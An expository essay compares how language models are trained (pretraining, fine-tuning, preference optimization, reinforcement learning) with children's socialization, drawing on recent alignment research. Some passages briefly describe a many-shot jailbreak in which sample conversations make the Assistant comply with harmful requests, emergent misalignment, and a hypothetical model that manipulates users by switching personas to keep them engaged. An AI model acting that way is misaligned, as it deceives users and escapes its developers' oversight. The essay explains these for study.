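# Pretraining, reinforcement learning and childhood socialization as sources of a language model's dispositions

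## How a language model is trained and how a child is socialized

People often compare pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, to a child's early upbringing, and the later stages of training to moral instruction. Critics object that children learn by acting, being corrected and forming relationships. To them, this looks more like the reinforcement learning that comes late in a model's training, while pretraining looks like watching other people's lives.

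One can accept both descriptions, as Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) do in *From Model Training to Model Raising*. They want developers to raise models somewhat as parents raise children. They write that pretraining leaves the deepest imprint on a model, and also that the model only observes during pretraining and begins to act afterwards. Researchers still dispute which stage fixes a model's dispositions, which are tendencies to act in a certain way across many situations, such as honesty or a wish to please.

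### The stages of training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the tokens before it. Its output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train the model in stages by changing these parameters little by little. The Allen Institute for AI documented the stages unusually fully in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), releasing the training data for each one along with the models.

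Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, with some from academic papers. One of those pages might contain the sentence "She asked if I liked her poem, and I told her the truth." After "the", the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the training step makes "truth" slightly more likely. On another page the writer might lie about the poem, and the model learns to predict that too. The result is a text predictor that can simulate many personas, meaning characters with consistent traits and values, including both honest and dishonest ones.

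Midtraining is the last part of pretraining. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on a smaller and more selected mix of text. A document might contain an encyclopedia passage about sonnets, then a question about the rhyme scheme and its answer. In the experiments in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), midtraining is roughly the final tenth of the tokens; for Olmo 3 it is 100 billion tokens, under 2 percent of the total. Usage varies, and *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats midtraining as a separate stage between pretraining and post-training. The boundary with later stages is also blurry in practice, since Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put sample instructions and worked reasoning into Olmo 3's midtraining mix to prepare the model for them.

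Post-training is all the training after pretraining, and it turns the text predictor into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates sample answers. For example, a user might ask, "Is my poem any good?", and the sample reply might praise the opening and admit that the last verse drags. The model learns to predict this reply and is not scored on replies of its own, so supervised fine-tuning is imitation, even though it happens late and shapes the assistant directly.

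In preference optimization, each example now holds two replies to the same question, such as one that mentions the poem's weak last verse and one that calls the poem flawless, with the better one marked. Training makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues built the pairs by taking the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a much weaker model. Training on these pairs raised the model's average benchmark score from 70.3 to 72.9, while training it to imitate only the better answers lowered the score to 64.5. The pairs evidently contain information that the better answers alone do not.

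In reinforcement learning, the training example is only the question. The model writes several replies, something scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. For mathematics problems, the Olmo 3 team used a program that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For open-ended conversation, they used another language model as a judge to give a score between 0 and 1. In the poem example, a judge that scores candor highly would reward the reply about the last verse, while one that scores flattery highly would reward the other.

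### The two formulas

Pretraining adjusts the parameters to minimize this quantity:

sum, over all tokens in the text, of −log p(next token | previous tokens)

Here p(next token | previous tokens) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was 0.5, the token adds 0.69 to the sum. If it was 0.01, the token adds 4.6, and if the model was certain and right, the token adds nothing. The sum measures how badly the model predicted the text. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) write the probability of a whole sequence as the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Logarithms turn products into sums, so lowering the sum is the same as raising the probability of the entire text. Supervised fine-tuning has an objective of the same form, which *Select and Improve* (2026) gives as the sum of log p(y | x) over pairs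 of a prompt x and a sample answer y.

Reinforcement learning changes the parameters in this direction:

average, over answers y that the model writes to prompt x, of R(y) × gradient of log p(y | x)

R(y) is the score of answer y, and the gradient of log p(y | x) is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the probability of y fastest. The formula comes from maximizing the average score, which is the sum over all answers of p(y | x) × R(y). The gradient of that sum is the sum of R(y) × gradient of p(y | x). The gradient of a quantity's logarithm is the quantity's gradient divided by the quantity, so the gradient of p(y | x) equals p(y | x) × gradient of log p(y | x). Substituting this gives a sum weighted by p(y | x), which is the average of R(y) × gradient of log p(y | x) over the answers the model writes.

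Both procedures, then, move the parameters so as to raise log p of some sequence of tokens. Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, derive imitation and reinforcement from one common objective, with imitation as the case in which every sequence has a weight of 1. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) contains a similar derivation, along with a warning that shared structure doesn't make the methods identical. The differences that matter here are who wrote the sequence and what weights it. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 they look like this:

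| Stage | Who wrote the text | Weight on a sequence | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | People | Always 1 | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | People and other models | Always 1 | 100 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Mostly other models | Always 1 | About 2.3 million examples |
| Preference optimization | Two other models | Positive for the better answer, negative for the worse | 200,000 pairs |
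| Reinforcement learning | The model itself | Score, compared with the model's other attempts | About 105,000 prompts |

Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so it can only reinforce ones that the model already writes occasionally. Lv and colleagues point out that it often fails on weak models because they never write an answer worth rewarding. Training on text written by others can introduce behavior that the model would never have produced on its own. Zhao and colleagues add that this difference isn't absolute, since strong guidance during reinforcement learning can also elicit answers that were previously out of reach.

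The weight matters because it can make a reply less likely as well as more likely. Olmo 3's reinforcement stage subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score. If the model writes four replies that score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the weights are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and the two replies that scored 0 become less likely. If all four score the same, the group contributes nothing and the Olmo team drops it. Pretraining has no equivalent. When "truth" becomes more likely, other words become less likely because the probabilities must sum to one, but nothing in the data marks any of them as a mistake.

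### Socialization and internalization

Socialization is the process by which a person comes to hold the norms and values of the people around them. The developmental psychologists Grusec and Davidov (2021) note in *Socializing Children* that it happens whenever someone enters a new group, such as when starting a job or emigrating, though most of the research concerns children. It includes both deliberate teaching and the example that parents set without meaning to. Children also influence their parents, sometimes talking them out of a rule or into giving up smoking, and they construct values from what they experience instead of copying them whole.

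Internalization is the step from obeying a norm under supervision to following it as one's own. A child who has internalized honesty tells the truth because it seems right, even when no adult could detect a lie. Many theorists regard internalization as the main goal of childrearing. Self-determination theory, an account of motivation by the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, treats it as a matter of degree. At one end, a girl admits breaking a vase because she fears punishment. Further along, she admits it because she would otherwise feel ashamed, then because she cares about honesty, and finally because honesty fits with everything else she believes about herself. Grusec and Davidov report that the psychologist Gerald Patterson thought the concept unnecessary because moment-to-moment family life is too complex for children to process mentally and so to internalize.

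Psychologists distinguish several channels of socialization. A child can learn a way of acting by observing others, without having to try it first. Reward and punishment make a child more or less likely to repeat something they have done. Explanation gives the child reasons, for instance by pointing out how a remark hurt a friend. The relationship with a parent is also a channel, because a child who trusts a parent to comfort them, or whose parent grants reasonable requests, has reason to cooperate in return.

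Grusec's *Principles of Effective Parenting* (2019) divides the same material into five domains, and its everyday examples show how the channels mix. In reciprocity, a father agrees to play a card game he finds dull, and later his daughter brings him the newspaper as soon as he asks. In group participation, parents who want their son to be kinder take him along to walk dogs at an animal shelter, where he both watches and practices kindness. Control combines punishment with explanation, because parents who discipline a child usually give reasons too. In protection, a parent comforts a frightened or unhappy child, and in guided learning, a parent teaches at the child's level. Grusec and Davidov conclude that socialization has no all-purpose mechanism, so a comparison between a training stage and childhood has to specify which part of childhood.

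### Resemblance of process and resemblance of role

Two kinds of learning are similar in process when they work in similar ways. For example, predicting the next word of a stranger's story is somewhat like a child watching strangers, and a score on a model's own answer is somewhat like a parent's praise. Two stages of learning are similar in role when they do the same job, which here is fixing lasting dispositions, whether or not they work in similar ways.

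A learning process that resembles childhood socialization may not shape character as much. A new employee learns the habits of an office much as a child would, by watching colleagues and noticing what earns the manager's approval, but few people would expect the first month in a job to settle whether the employee is honest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) follows the philosopher of science Mary Hesse in separating the similarities between two domains from the relations, often causal, within each domain. Its example of a weak analogy is Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that other planets may be inhabited, since like Earth they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. Reid did not explain which of these features made Earth habitable. Comparing a model's training to childhood can go wrong in the same way. Children and models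 both take in a great deal of other people's behavior, but we can learn little from this similarity about where a model's honesty comes from unless observation is what makes honesty last in children and does the same in models.

Experiments can test whether pretraining or reinforcement learning plays the role of childhood. If pretraining does, two models with different pretraining texts and identical later training should go on behaving differently, and later training in another direction should have shallow effects or wear off. If reinforcement learning does, the same two models should become alike after the same reinforcement learning, and whatever it taught them should resist further training. Perhaps neither stage does, for instance if each round of training overwrites the one before. The remark that pretraining is "like watching" does not by itself support any of these predictions. Pietsch's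 *A causal approach to analogy* separates predictive analogies from conceptual ones, and much of the talk about a model's childhood seems to be conceptual. It offers a useful way to describe training but makes no predictions that could turn out wrong.

### What counts as durable

A durable disposition is one that survives later training or pressure in another direction. In a child, the nearest sign is good conduct that continues when nobody is checking. Heikamp, Trommsdorff and colleagues (2013), in *Kindergarten children's attachment security, inhibitory control, and the internalization of rules*, asked the mothers of 82 German kindergarten children to rate statements such as "Rarely repeats previously prohibited behavior even if adult is not present." Other researchers leave a child alone with forbidden objects and watch. The questionnaire's weakness is that a mother has to guess what her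 child does when she is away. *Don’t touch*, a study of toddlers and their older siblings, gives some support for parents' ratings. Both parents rated the toddlers at 18, 24 and 36 months, and those who more often touched a gift they were supposed to leave alone tended to get lower ratings, although touching at 24 months was linked only to the ratings a year later. Neither method alone establishes full durability, which would mean that the conduct lasts for years and holds up against, say, friends who think lying is clever.

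For a model, a prompt that gives no hint of a test corresponds to the absent adult, and more training corresponds to the passing years. Tice and colleagues trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, varying only the text about AI systems, and then gave all four the same post-training to see which differences in behavior survived. They tracked what they call an alignment prior, the mix of aligned and misaligned behavior that a model draws on before post-training when a prompt casts it as a particular persona, such as an AI assistant. They measured it with 4,174 short scenarios, each offering two possible actions. Choosing between two written options is rather indirect evidence of how a model would act on a real task, much as a mother's rating is indirect evidence of how her child behaves.

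Post-training in that experiment used supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization but not reinforcement learning, which might still remove a difference that lasted through the other two. A harder test would train a model directly against the disposition and check whether it returns.

Model researchers can run controlled experiments that psychologists often cannot. Grusec points out that randomly assigning parents to different forms of discipline would be difficult or unethical, and that a kind child with warm parents may be kind partly because of shared genes. A developer can rerun a training stage with one thing changed, or save the model after each stage and compare the copies. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses such copies from three base models. For one of them, Olmo 3 7B, three lines of post-training start from the same base model. The third applies reinforcement learning directly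 to that model, without supervised fine-tuning, which lets researchers examine what reinforcement does to a raw text predictor.

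## The case for pretraining as the model's childhood

People who see pretraining as a model's childhood often begin with the amount of text involved. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning used 2.3 million sample answers. Even if these averaged a thousand tokens each, they would total less than a two-thousandth of the text the model had already seen.

The size of the pretraining data proves little by itself, since a few late examples could count for more than many early ones. The better argument is that post-training acts on what the model has already learned, including some representation of honesty, of flattery and of the sorts of people who tend toward each. Similarly, a teacher's praise for telling the truth only works on children who know what a lie is.

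### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) is the most developed version of this argument. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published it in February. Marks, Lindsey and Olah do not claim to have originated the basic idea, which Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus proposed in 2022.

Marks and colleagues argue that predicting what people write requires modeling people. In one of their examples, the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the model as it stood after pretraining) continues a story about Linda, who asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a senior job. Linda doesn't know that David wants the job himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. A model that doesn't represent David's ambition might give the word "lukewarm" a probability of 0.01, which adds 4.6 to the loss that pretraining minimizes.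 A model that keeps track of what David wants might give it 0.2, which adds only 1.6. Pretraining applies this pressure over trillions of tokens, and the resulting model can simulate politicians, forum users, fictional robots and many others. Marks and colleagues compare it to an author who has to understand the psychology of every character in the book.

A base model can already serve as a crude assistant. The developer formats the input as a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant, and the model writes what that character would probably reply. Askell and colleagues did this in 2021 by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's question. In the persona selection model, post-training keeps this arrangement and refines the character, for instance by making the Assistant better informed. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection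 model*, a shorter summary for general readers, these refinements stay roughly within the space of existing personas. Marks and colleagues are wary of attributing goals to the language model, but they think it reasonable to attribute them to the Assistant, just as one can discuss what Hamlet wants.

Post-training can still teach new skills. No character in the pretraining text knew the format that Anthropic's models use to call other software, so the model learns during post-training that the Assistant knows it. Post-training also leaves several versions of the Assistant possible, and the conversation so far can favor one over another. Marks and colleagues explain some attacks on AI systems this way. An attacker fills the prompt with sample conversations in which the Assistant agrees to harmful requests, and the model takes them as overwhelming evidence that this Assistant agrees to everything.

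### Selection as weighing evidence

According to Marks and colleagues, pretraining gives the model a probability distribution over possible Assistants, and each post-training example shifts probability toward the ones who would have written it. This is Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

Suppose that after pretraining the Assistant is a flatterer with probability 90 percent and a candid critic with probability 10 percent. Developers then train the model on replies that mention a poem's weak last verse. If the critic writes such a reply 60 percent of the time and the flatterer 20 percent of the time, each example is three times likelier under the critic. The rule is:

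odds of critic to flatterer after n examples = (10 / 90) × 3ⁿ

| Examples seen | Critic : flatterer | Probability of the critic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 3 : 9 | 25% |
| 2 | 9 : 9 | 50% |
| 3 | 27 : 9 | 75% |
| 4 | 81 : 9 | 90% |
| 5 | 243 : 9 | 96% |

After the five examples, the model will probably criticize where it would probably have flattered before. The examples haven't taught it what candor is, because it could already play a critic before it saw them.

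Updating of this kind would explain why narrow training sometimes has broad effects. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and said there were 38 US states. If the training examples are evidence about who is speaking, they make a 19th-century speaker more likely, and with it the other beliefs of that century. Learning only a habit about birds wouldn't have this effect. Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad conduct makes a model behave badly elsewhere, the same way.

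The weakness of this explanation is that nobody can measure the 90, the 10 or the 3 in a real model beforehand. Old bird names suggest a 19th-century speaker, but the web holds far more text by living people than by dead ones, and some living people like old field guides. If the model had kept writing like a present-day speaker, someone could have explained that with the same theory and a different guess about the starting odds. The persona selection model would have stronger support if its proponents had predicted results numerically in advance.

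Some argue that post-training can't install a value that no character in the pretraining text had. This holds only if a character with that value starts with a probability of exactly zero, since zero times any power of three is zero. If the character starts at one in a million, and each example is three times as likely under it as under any other character, it becomes the most probable explanation after 13 examples, and post-training uses millions.

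Missing characters are probably rare, then, but Marks and colleagues suggest some examples. Humans and fictional robots are seldom at ease with being switched off, and they seldom have to cooperate with many copies of themselves. Marks and colleagues want developers to write new stories about admirable AI systems that show traits like these and add them to pretraining or midtraining, much as Tice and colleagues added text about AI behavior in their alignment pretraining experiments.

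The result of Bayesian updating also doesn't depend on the order of the evidence. Multiplying the same factors in a different sequence gives the same product, so an ideal reasoner who saw the five poem replies before the rest of the web would end with the same probabilities. The selection account alone is therefore no reason to think it matters that pretraining comes first, and any such reason has to come from how the characters form.

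### How early the characters form

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, examined 17 copies of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 that its developers saved at different points in pretraining. They had each copy write about a character called Alex, who was cruel in some prompts and harmless in others, and recorded the model's internal activity. The average difference between the two cases is a persona vector, a direction in that activity that corresponds to cruelty. To check that this direction affects the model's behavior, they added it to the model's activity while the model answered neutral questions and measured how much crueler the answers became.

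The model had a usable direction for cruelty after 0.22 percent of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. Vectors from very early copies of the model also made the finished, post-trained assistant crueler. These early vectors were rough, with a cosine similarity to the final ones of about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Other traits developed at different rates, and humor had barely appeared by the end of pretraining.

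Other work on models' internal activity fits this. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), simple classifiers detected emotional content as accurately in base models as in post-trained ones. Marks and colleagues also cite a study by Lu and colleagues of the direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction exists in base models too, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

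Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly the model expresses it. But a disposition is largely a matter of how strongly and how often a model expresses a trait. Any capable model can write flattery when asked, and what matters to a user is how often it flatters unprompted. In their data, steering the model toward cruelty or flattery became less effective only after preference optimization. Their results are good evidence that pretraining forms the concept of flattery, but much weaker evidence that it determines how often users will encounter flattery.

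The same problem affects the comparisons between base and post-trained models that Marks and colleagues rely on. In one, fewer than 1 percent of the internal features were specific to the post-trained model. That small share seems to favor pretraining heavily, but such features often relate to refusing requests, responding to false information or answering questions about the model's emotions, which is where one would look for an assistant's dispositions. Marks and colleagues add that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

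### Whether anything outside the Assistant has aims

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for everything an AI system does. One extreme view is named after a popular drawing of a shoggoth, an alien monster, behind a friendly mask. On this view, the language model has its own goals and plays the Assistant only to achieve them. At the other extreme, the language model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals.

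They also describe a possibility in between. A model rewarded for keeping users engaged might learn to maintain several personalities, estimate how bored the user is, and switch personalities when the estimate gets too high. None of the personalities would care about engagement, but the system as a whole would pursue it.

An aim like that would not come from the pretraining text, so more care over the model's "childhood" would not have prevented it. Reinforcement learning can produce aims without any characters to draw on. Programs have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go starting from random parameters, with no human games to imitate. Marks and colleagues offer two reasons why language models might be different. Post-training may mostly bring out abilities the model already has. And when a model can already simulate people who pursue goals, adapting that machinery is probably easier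 for the training process than building something new, much as evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones for different uses in different animals. They expect the first reason to weaken as developers do more post-training. They had not noticed the persona selection model's predictions getting worse during 2025, when post-training grew rapidly, though they describe this as an intuition.

One of their experiments is hard to reconcile with either extreme. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message, written in the user's voice, about a coin flip that decides the Assistant's task. If the coin lands heads, the Assistant will work out the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, and if it lands tails, it will write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent.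 Across 50 variations, it systematically favored whichever result led to the task the Assistant prefers, while the base model usually gave each side about 50 percent.

The Assistant's tastes should not have mattered, because the model was writing the user's words. The language model may have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits may show up in every character the model writes. Marks and colleagues don't think the experiment can show which explanation is right.

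### Raising a model from the first token

If character forms during pretraining, developers could try to teach values then. In a January 2026 proposal in *Communications of the ACM*, Aydin and colleagues compare current practice to putting lipstick on a pig, because developers add values only after the model has its abilities. They propose five changes, all to the training text, and the model would still learn by predicting the next token.

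The first change is to present everything from the viewpoint of a single "I", so that the text of *Moby Dick* would follow a line such as "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*." This is meant to give the model a default character to which developers can attach values, in place of a mixture of everyone who has posted on the web. Next, the text would present facts as part of someone's experience. For example, the model might get an account of learning forestry from a kind grandfather who also talks about taking care of the land, rather than an encyclopedia entry. The "I" would also take part in conversations, as a student, a friend or a family member. Developers would put the documents in a sensible order instead of shuffling them, with simple definitions of honesty early on, historical cases of corruption later, and hard dilemmas from journalism and medicine near the end. Finally, the text would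 reflect a chosen set of values from the first token.

Aydin and colleagues concede that today's models are never true participants in the conversations they read during pretraining. This complicates their comparison with a child, because they think people develop empathy, trust and reciprocity by taking part in social life, not by watching it.

Their remedy is to have the model predict scripted dialogues in which the "I" speaks. It's doubtful that this supplies what is missing. When the model learns to predict that the "I" answers "That makes sense, grandpa," someone else has written the line, the model hasn't chosen it, and nothing happens as a result. This may be enough for someone who accepts the persona selection model, since the aim is to make one good character more probable than the rest. But it won't satisfy someone who thinks that children become trustworthy through real dealings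 with other people, because predicting a script involves no such dealings.

Aydin and colleagues propose producing trillions of tokens of such text by having existing AI assistants rewrite the current corpus. The assistants' values come partly from post-training, and Aydin and colleagues expect the same values to be much harder to dislodge in a new model trained on the rewritten text than in the assistants themselves. This can be tested, because the old and new models would hold similar values acquired at different stages of training.

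### Human values as learned concepts

One answer to the concession is that children may also get most of their values by taking in what others say and do. Beren Millidge, who has studied neuroscience and machine learning, defends this view in *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023). Millidge argues that much of the brain learns as a language model does, by predicting its input. A child hears adults call some acts kind and others cheating, and forms concepts of kindness and cheating that roughly match those of the surrounding culture. Parents' lectures about honesty are also part of the input the child learns from.

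Reward comes later, for example when people approve of the child being kind. Kindness then gains a positive association, which spreads to related concepts. Millidge thinks this is why logically unrelated political opinions so often go together. Food, pain and other basic rewards guide behavior when they are at stake, but in a comfortable life they seldom are. People then ask themselves what they should do, and they answer using the concepts they have learned.

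Steven Byrnes, whose ideas inspired much of this account, looks for the origin of human values in innate reward circuits deep in the brain. Millidge argues instead that the values people would want an AI system to have are mostly concepts from language and culture. Millidge supports this with everyday observations, such as that people sometimes change their values after reading a book or joining a new culture. The essay contains no evidence about how children develop, and Millidge calls it speculative and almost certainly wrong in many respects.

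Even if Millidge's account is right, it only partly supports the pretraining view. It holds that prediction determines which values a person can conceive of, while reinforcement does much to determine which of them the person acts on. The persona selection model divides the roles of pretraining and post-training in a similar way. But a child receives approval and disapproval while still forming concepts, whereas a language model forms nearly all of its concepts before post-training.

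### What the view predicts

If pretraining is like childhood, the same material should have a more lasting effect early in training than late. Aydin and colleagues suspect that the window for deep change may already have closed by the end of pretraining. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, build on both proposals and argue that values present from the start may persist more strongly. Testing this requires training two models on the same documents in different orders. If they behave alike after the same post-training, order doesn't matter, and pretraining's influence would come from its size alone. The persona selection model could still be right, because Bayesian updating doesn't depend on order, but the comparison with childhood would be much weaker.

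If pretraining is the model's childhood, post-training should select among characters that already exist and fail to install values that are absent. Post-training can easily amplify a value that starts with even a tiny probability, so for a clean test, researchers would have to remove every trace of a value from the pretraining text and then try to teach it in post-training. The view also implies that a model trained on one habit of a character will pick up the character's other habits, as with the bird names. A lasting disposition that resembled nothing in the pretraining text would count against the view, especially if it matched what training had rewarded.

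The prediction that models under later pressure should drift back toward the tendencies they had after pretraining doesn't follow from Bayesian updating either. In the poem example, a reply that doesn't mention the weak verse is twice as likely under the flatterer as under the critic (80 percent against 40), so it takes about eight such replies to undo the five candid ones. Training on something unrelated, such as arithmetic, shouldn't change the odds. Predicting drift requires the further assumption that post-training is so shallow that almost any disturbance wears it away. Aydin and colleagues assume this when they describe current safeguards as a coating.

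A fair test of the prediction that a model returns to its pretrained dispositions would run in both directions. If a model that flattered after pretraining and learned candor in post-training goes back to flattering when it is trained on arithmetic, the result fits the prediction, but flattery might just be the easier habit. The prediction is much more convincing if a second model, candid after pretraining and then trained to flatter, becomes candid again after the same arithmetic training.

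## The case for reinforcement as the model's childhood

Some critics think the usual comparison is backwards, and that reinforcement learning resembles childhood more than pretraining does. A child does something, other people respond, and the child changes. Nothing like this happens to a model until post-training, and then mainly in reinforcement learning.

### Turing's child machine

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, that programmers should write a simple program resembling a child's mind and then educate it. He estimated that writing an adult mind directly would take about sixty people fifty years. He compared the newborn brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets.

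Turing suggested teaching a child machine partly with punishment and reward signals. A punishment signal would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward signal would make it more likely to. The reinforcement stage of Olmo 3's training follows nearly the same rule. Turing noted that the rule doesn't require the machine to have feelings. He taught one small machine a few things this way, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to be a real success.

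Turing also thought that punishments and rewards could "at best be a part of the teaching process". If a teacher has no other means of communication, the amount of information conveyed cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. Turing imagined that a child would be very sore after learning "Casabianca", a poem that schoolchildren used to recite, by guessing the text and receiving a blow for every wrong guess. The machine therefore needs "unemotional" channels, such as a language for giving orders. The teacher would use rewards to train it to obey orders, and would then teach it mostly by giving orders.

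The same limit applies to language models. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. In pretraining, a single token that the model had given a probability of 0.01 carries 6.6 bits. Scores are a poor way to teach a model a poem, but a disposition may need far less information. If a model can already write both candid and flattering replies, telling it which to prefer takes only a few bits. Turing's limit is thus a strong objection to the idea that reward can supply a model's knowledge, but only a weak objection to the idea that it can shape the model's character. In Turing's own scheme, reward instills obedience, which is a disposition.

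### Sutton on how infants learn

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made a modern version of the argument in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Richard Sutton* in September 2025. Sutton said that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without being given examples of the right movements, and that they learn by trying things and seeing what happens.

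Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with a former student, Khurram Javed. He returned to the point in a podcast episode, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), saying that a teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but not which muscles to move to say "Paris". Javed added that if he moved his mouth and tongue exactly as Sutton does, a different sound would come out.

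Sutton also claims that a text predictor has no standard of right and wrong. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so an agent can check its beliefs about what to do against the results. A person in a conversation might say many different things next, and the training doesn't make any of them the right one. The lack of a standard matters for character too, since a model in pretraining learns to predict liars as well as honest people.

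Patel suggested that predicting the next token is itself a goal. Sutton disagreed, arguing that a goal has to involve changing the world and that a model predicting incoming tokens has no influence on them.

Sutton was discussing intelligence, however, and he doesn't think that post-training supplies what pretraining lacks. When Patel mentioned models that had learned to solve olympiad problems, Sutton replied that mathematics resembles planning, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world. He also objects that a model's parameters normally stop changing once developers release it. People who regard post-training as the model's childhood can use his account of infants, but their claim that scored replies are close enough to an infant's experience doesn't come from him.

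### Patel's replies

Patel answered that children copy others all the time, and cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on cultural learning. Hunting seals in the Arctic involves making bait, finding the seal and preparing the meat so that it isn't poisonous, and nobody could work out all of this alone. Young hunters copy their elders, perhaps adjusting a step, and the knowledge accumulates over generations.

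Sutton accepted Henrich's account but called this kind of imitation "a small thing on top of" trial and error and prediction. He said that humans are animals first, and that someone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

This answer does not explain well where honesty comes from. Squirrels have no norms against lying, so the small thing humans have on top may contain most of what parents mean by character. Sutton told Sequoia that learning from others is extremely important, though he still denied that any animal receives examples of correct output. A better defense of his position would be that imitation depends on motivation, since, as Steven Byrnes argues, people imitate because they want to.

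Sutton also asked Patel what infants imitate in their first six months. *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* (Nagy, Pilling and colleagues, 2019) reported that 42 newborns, none more than three days old, imitated gestures such as sticking out the tongue. But *Neonatal Imitation* (Vincini, Jhang and colleagues, 2017) had described it as unsettled whether newborns imitate, so neither side can rely heavily on the evidence.

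Patel's other reply was that imitation is reinforcement learning with a very short horizon. The model predicts a token and adjusts to the real one, as a toddler adjusts after getting a word wrong. In a follow-up, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel described each token as a separate episode, with a reward that depends on how well the model predicted it.

The formulas for the two kinds of training allow a check. Suppose the model writes one token and scores 1 if it matches the token t in the text, and 0 otherwise. Every other token contributes nothing to the average, so the reinforcement step is:

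p(t) × gradient of log p(t)

The pretraining step is the gradient of log p(t), and the average reinforcement step is that gradient multiplied by p(t). Both steps make t more likely, so Patel is right about the direction. But if the model gives t a probability of 0.01, the reinforcement step is a hundred times smaller, because the model rarely writes t and so rarely earns the reward. Pretraining therefore teaches unfamiliar things much faster.

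Sutton's objection still holds despite the calculation, though. The next token in the training text is the same whatever the model predicts, whereas a toddler who asks for the wrong toy gets that toy.

### Children as experimenters

If responses to a child's own acts matter, children who get them should learn more than children who only hear the same things. The review *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes a test of this with nine-month-olds. Some babies heard their mothers answer their babbling with a vowel or a simple word, while others heard recordings of their mothers' responses that weren't timed to the babbling. Only the babies whose mothers answered them took up patterns from their mothers' speech. Pretraining is more like the recordings, since the text doesn't depend on what the model does.

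The psychologist Michael Goldstein and colleagues found that eight-month-olds made more speechlike sounds when their mothers encouraged them with well-timed smiles and touches than when the mothers offered words to imitate (*Babble Rousers*, Science News).

These results concern sounds, and learning to speak may differ from learning to be honest. Responses also seem to matter less in the first weeks of life. *The functional architecture of mother-infant communication* observed mothers and babies through the first nine weeks. The mothers responded to only a minority of the babies' behaviors, and the study found no evidence that frequent responses reinforced the babies' smiles and other social expressions.

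Children also experiment without anyone responding. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes studies from the 1970s in which a psychologist tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile above the crib. Three-month-old babies learned to kick to make the mobile move, and they kept kicking even when they only glanced at it briefly to check that it still worked. In a recent version, babies alternated between kicking and lying still, which gave them less movement to enjoy but showed them what their kicking did.

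Yiu, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and their co-authors think that children find control itself rewarding. They measure control as empowerment, the amount of information that an agent's actions carry about their outcomes. In one experiment, children and adults watched three machines that turned a star into another star. The first always produced the same size, the second produced a size that matched the slot the star went into, and the third produced sizes at random. If someone uses three slots equally often, the second machine has an empowerment of log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The other two have none, because the choice of slot doesn't affect the size. When asked to make an extra small star, 46 percent of the children and 81 percent of the adults chose the right slot on the second machine, where guessing would give 33 percent.

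Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, argues that a long, protected childhood exists partly to give children room to experiment. In one study from Gopnik's laboratory, placing some blocks on a machine earned a reward, while placing others brought a loss. The losing blocks shared a combination of features, such as being black with stripes. After one loss, adults tended to avoid, say, every black block, so they never found out that black blocks with spots were fine. Preschoolers kept trying all the blocks and learned the rule. However, *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* cites contrary work in which older children explored more broadly than younger ones.

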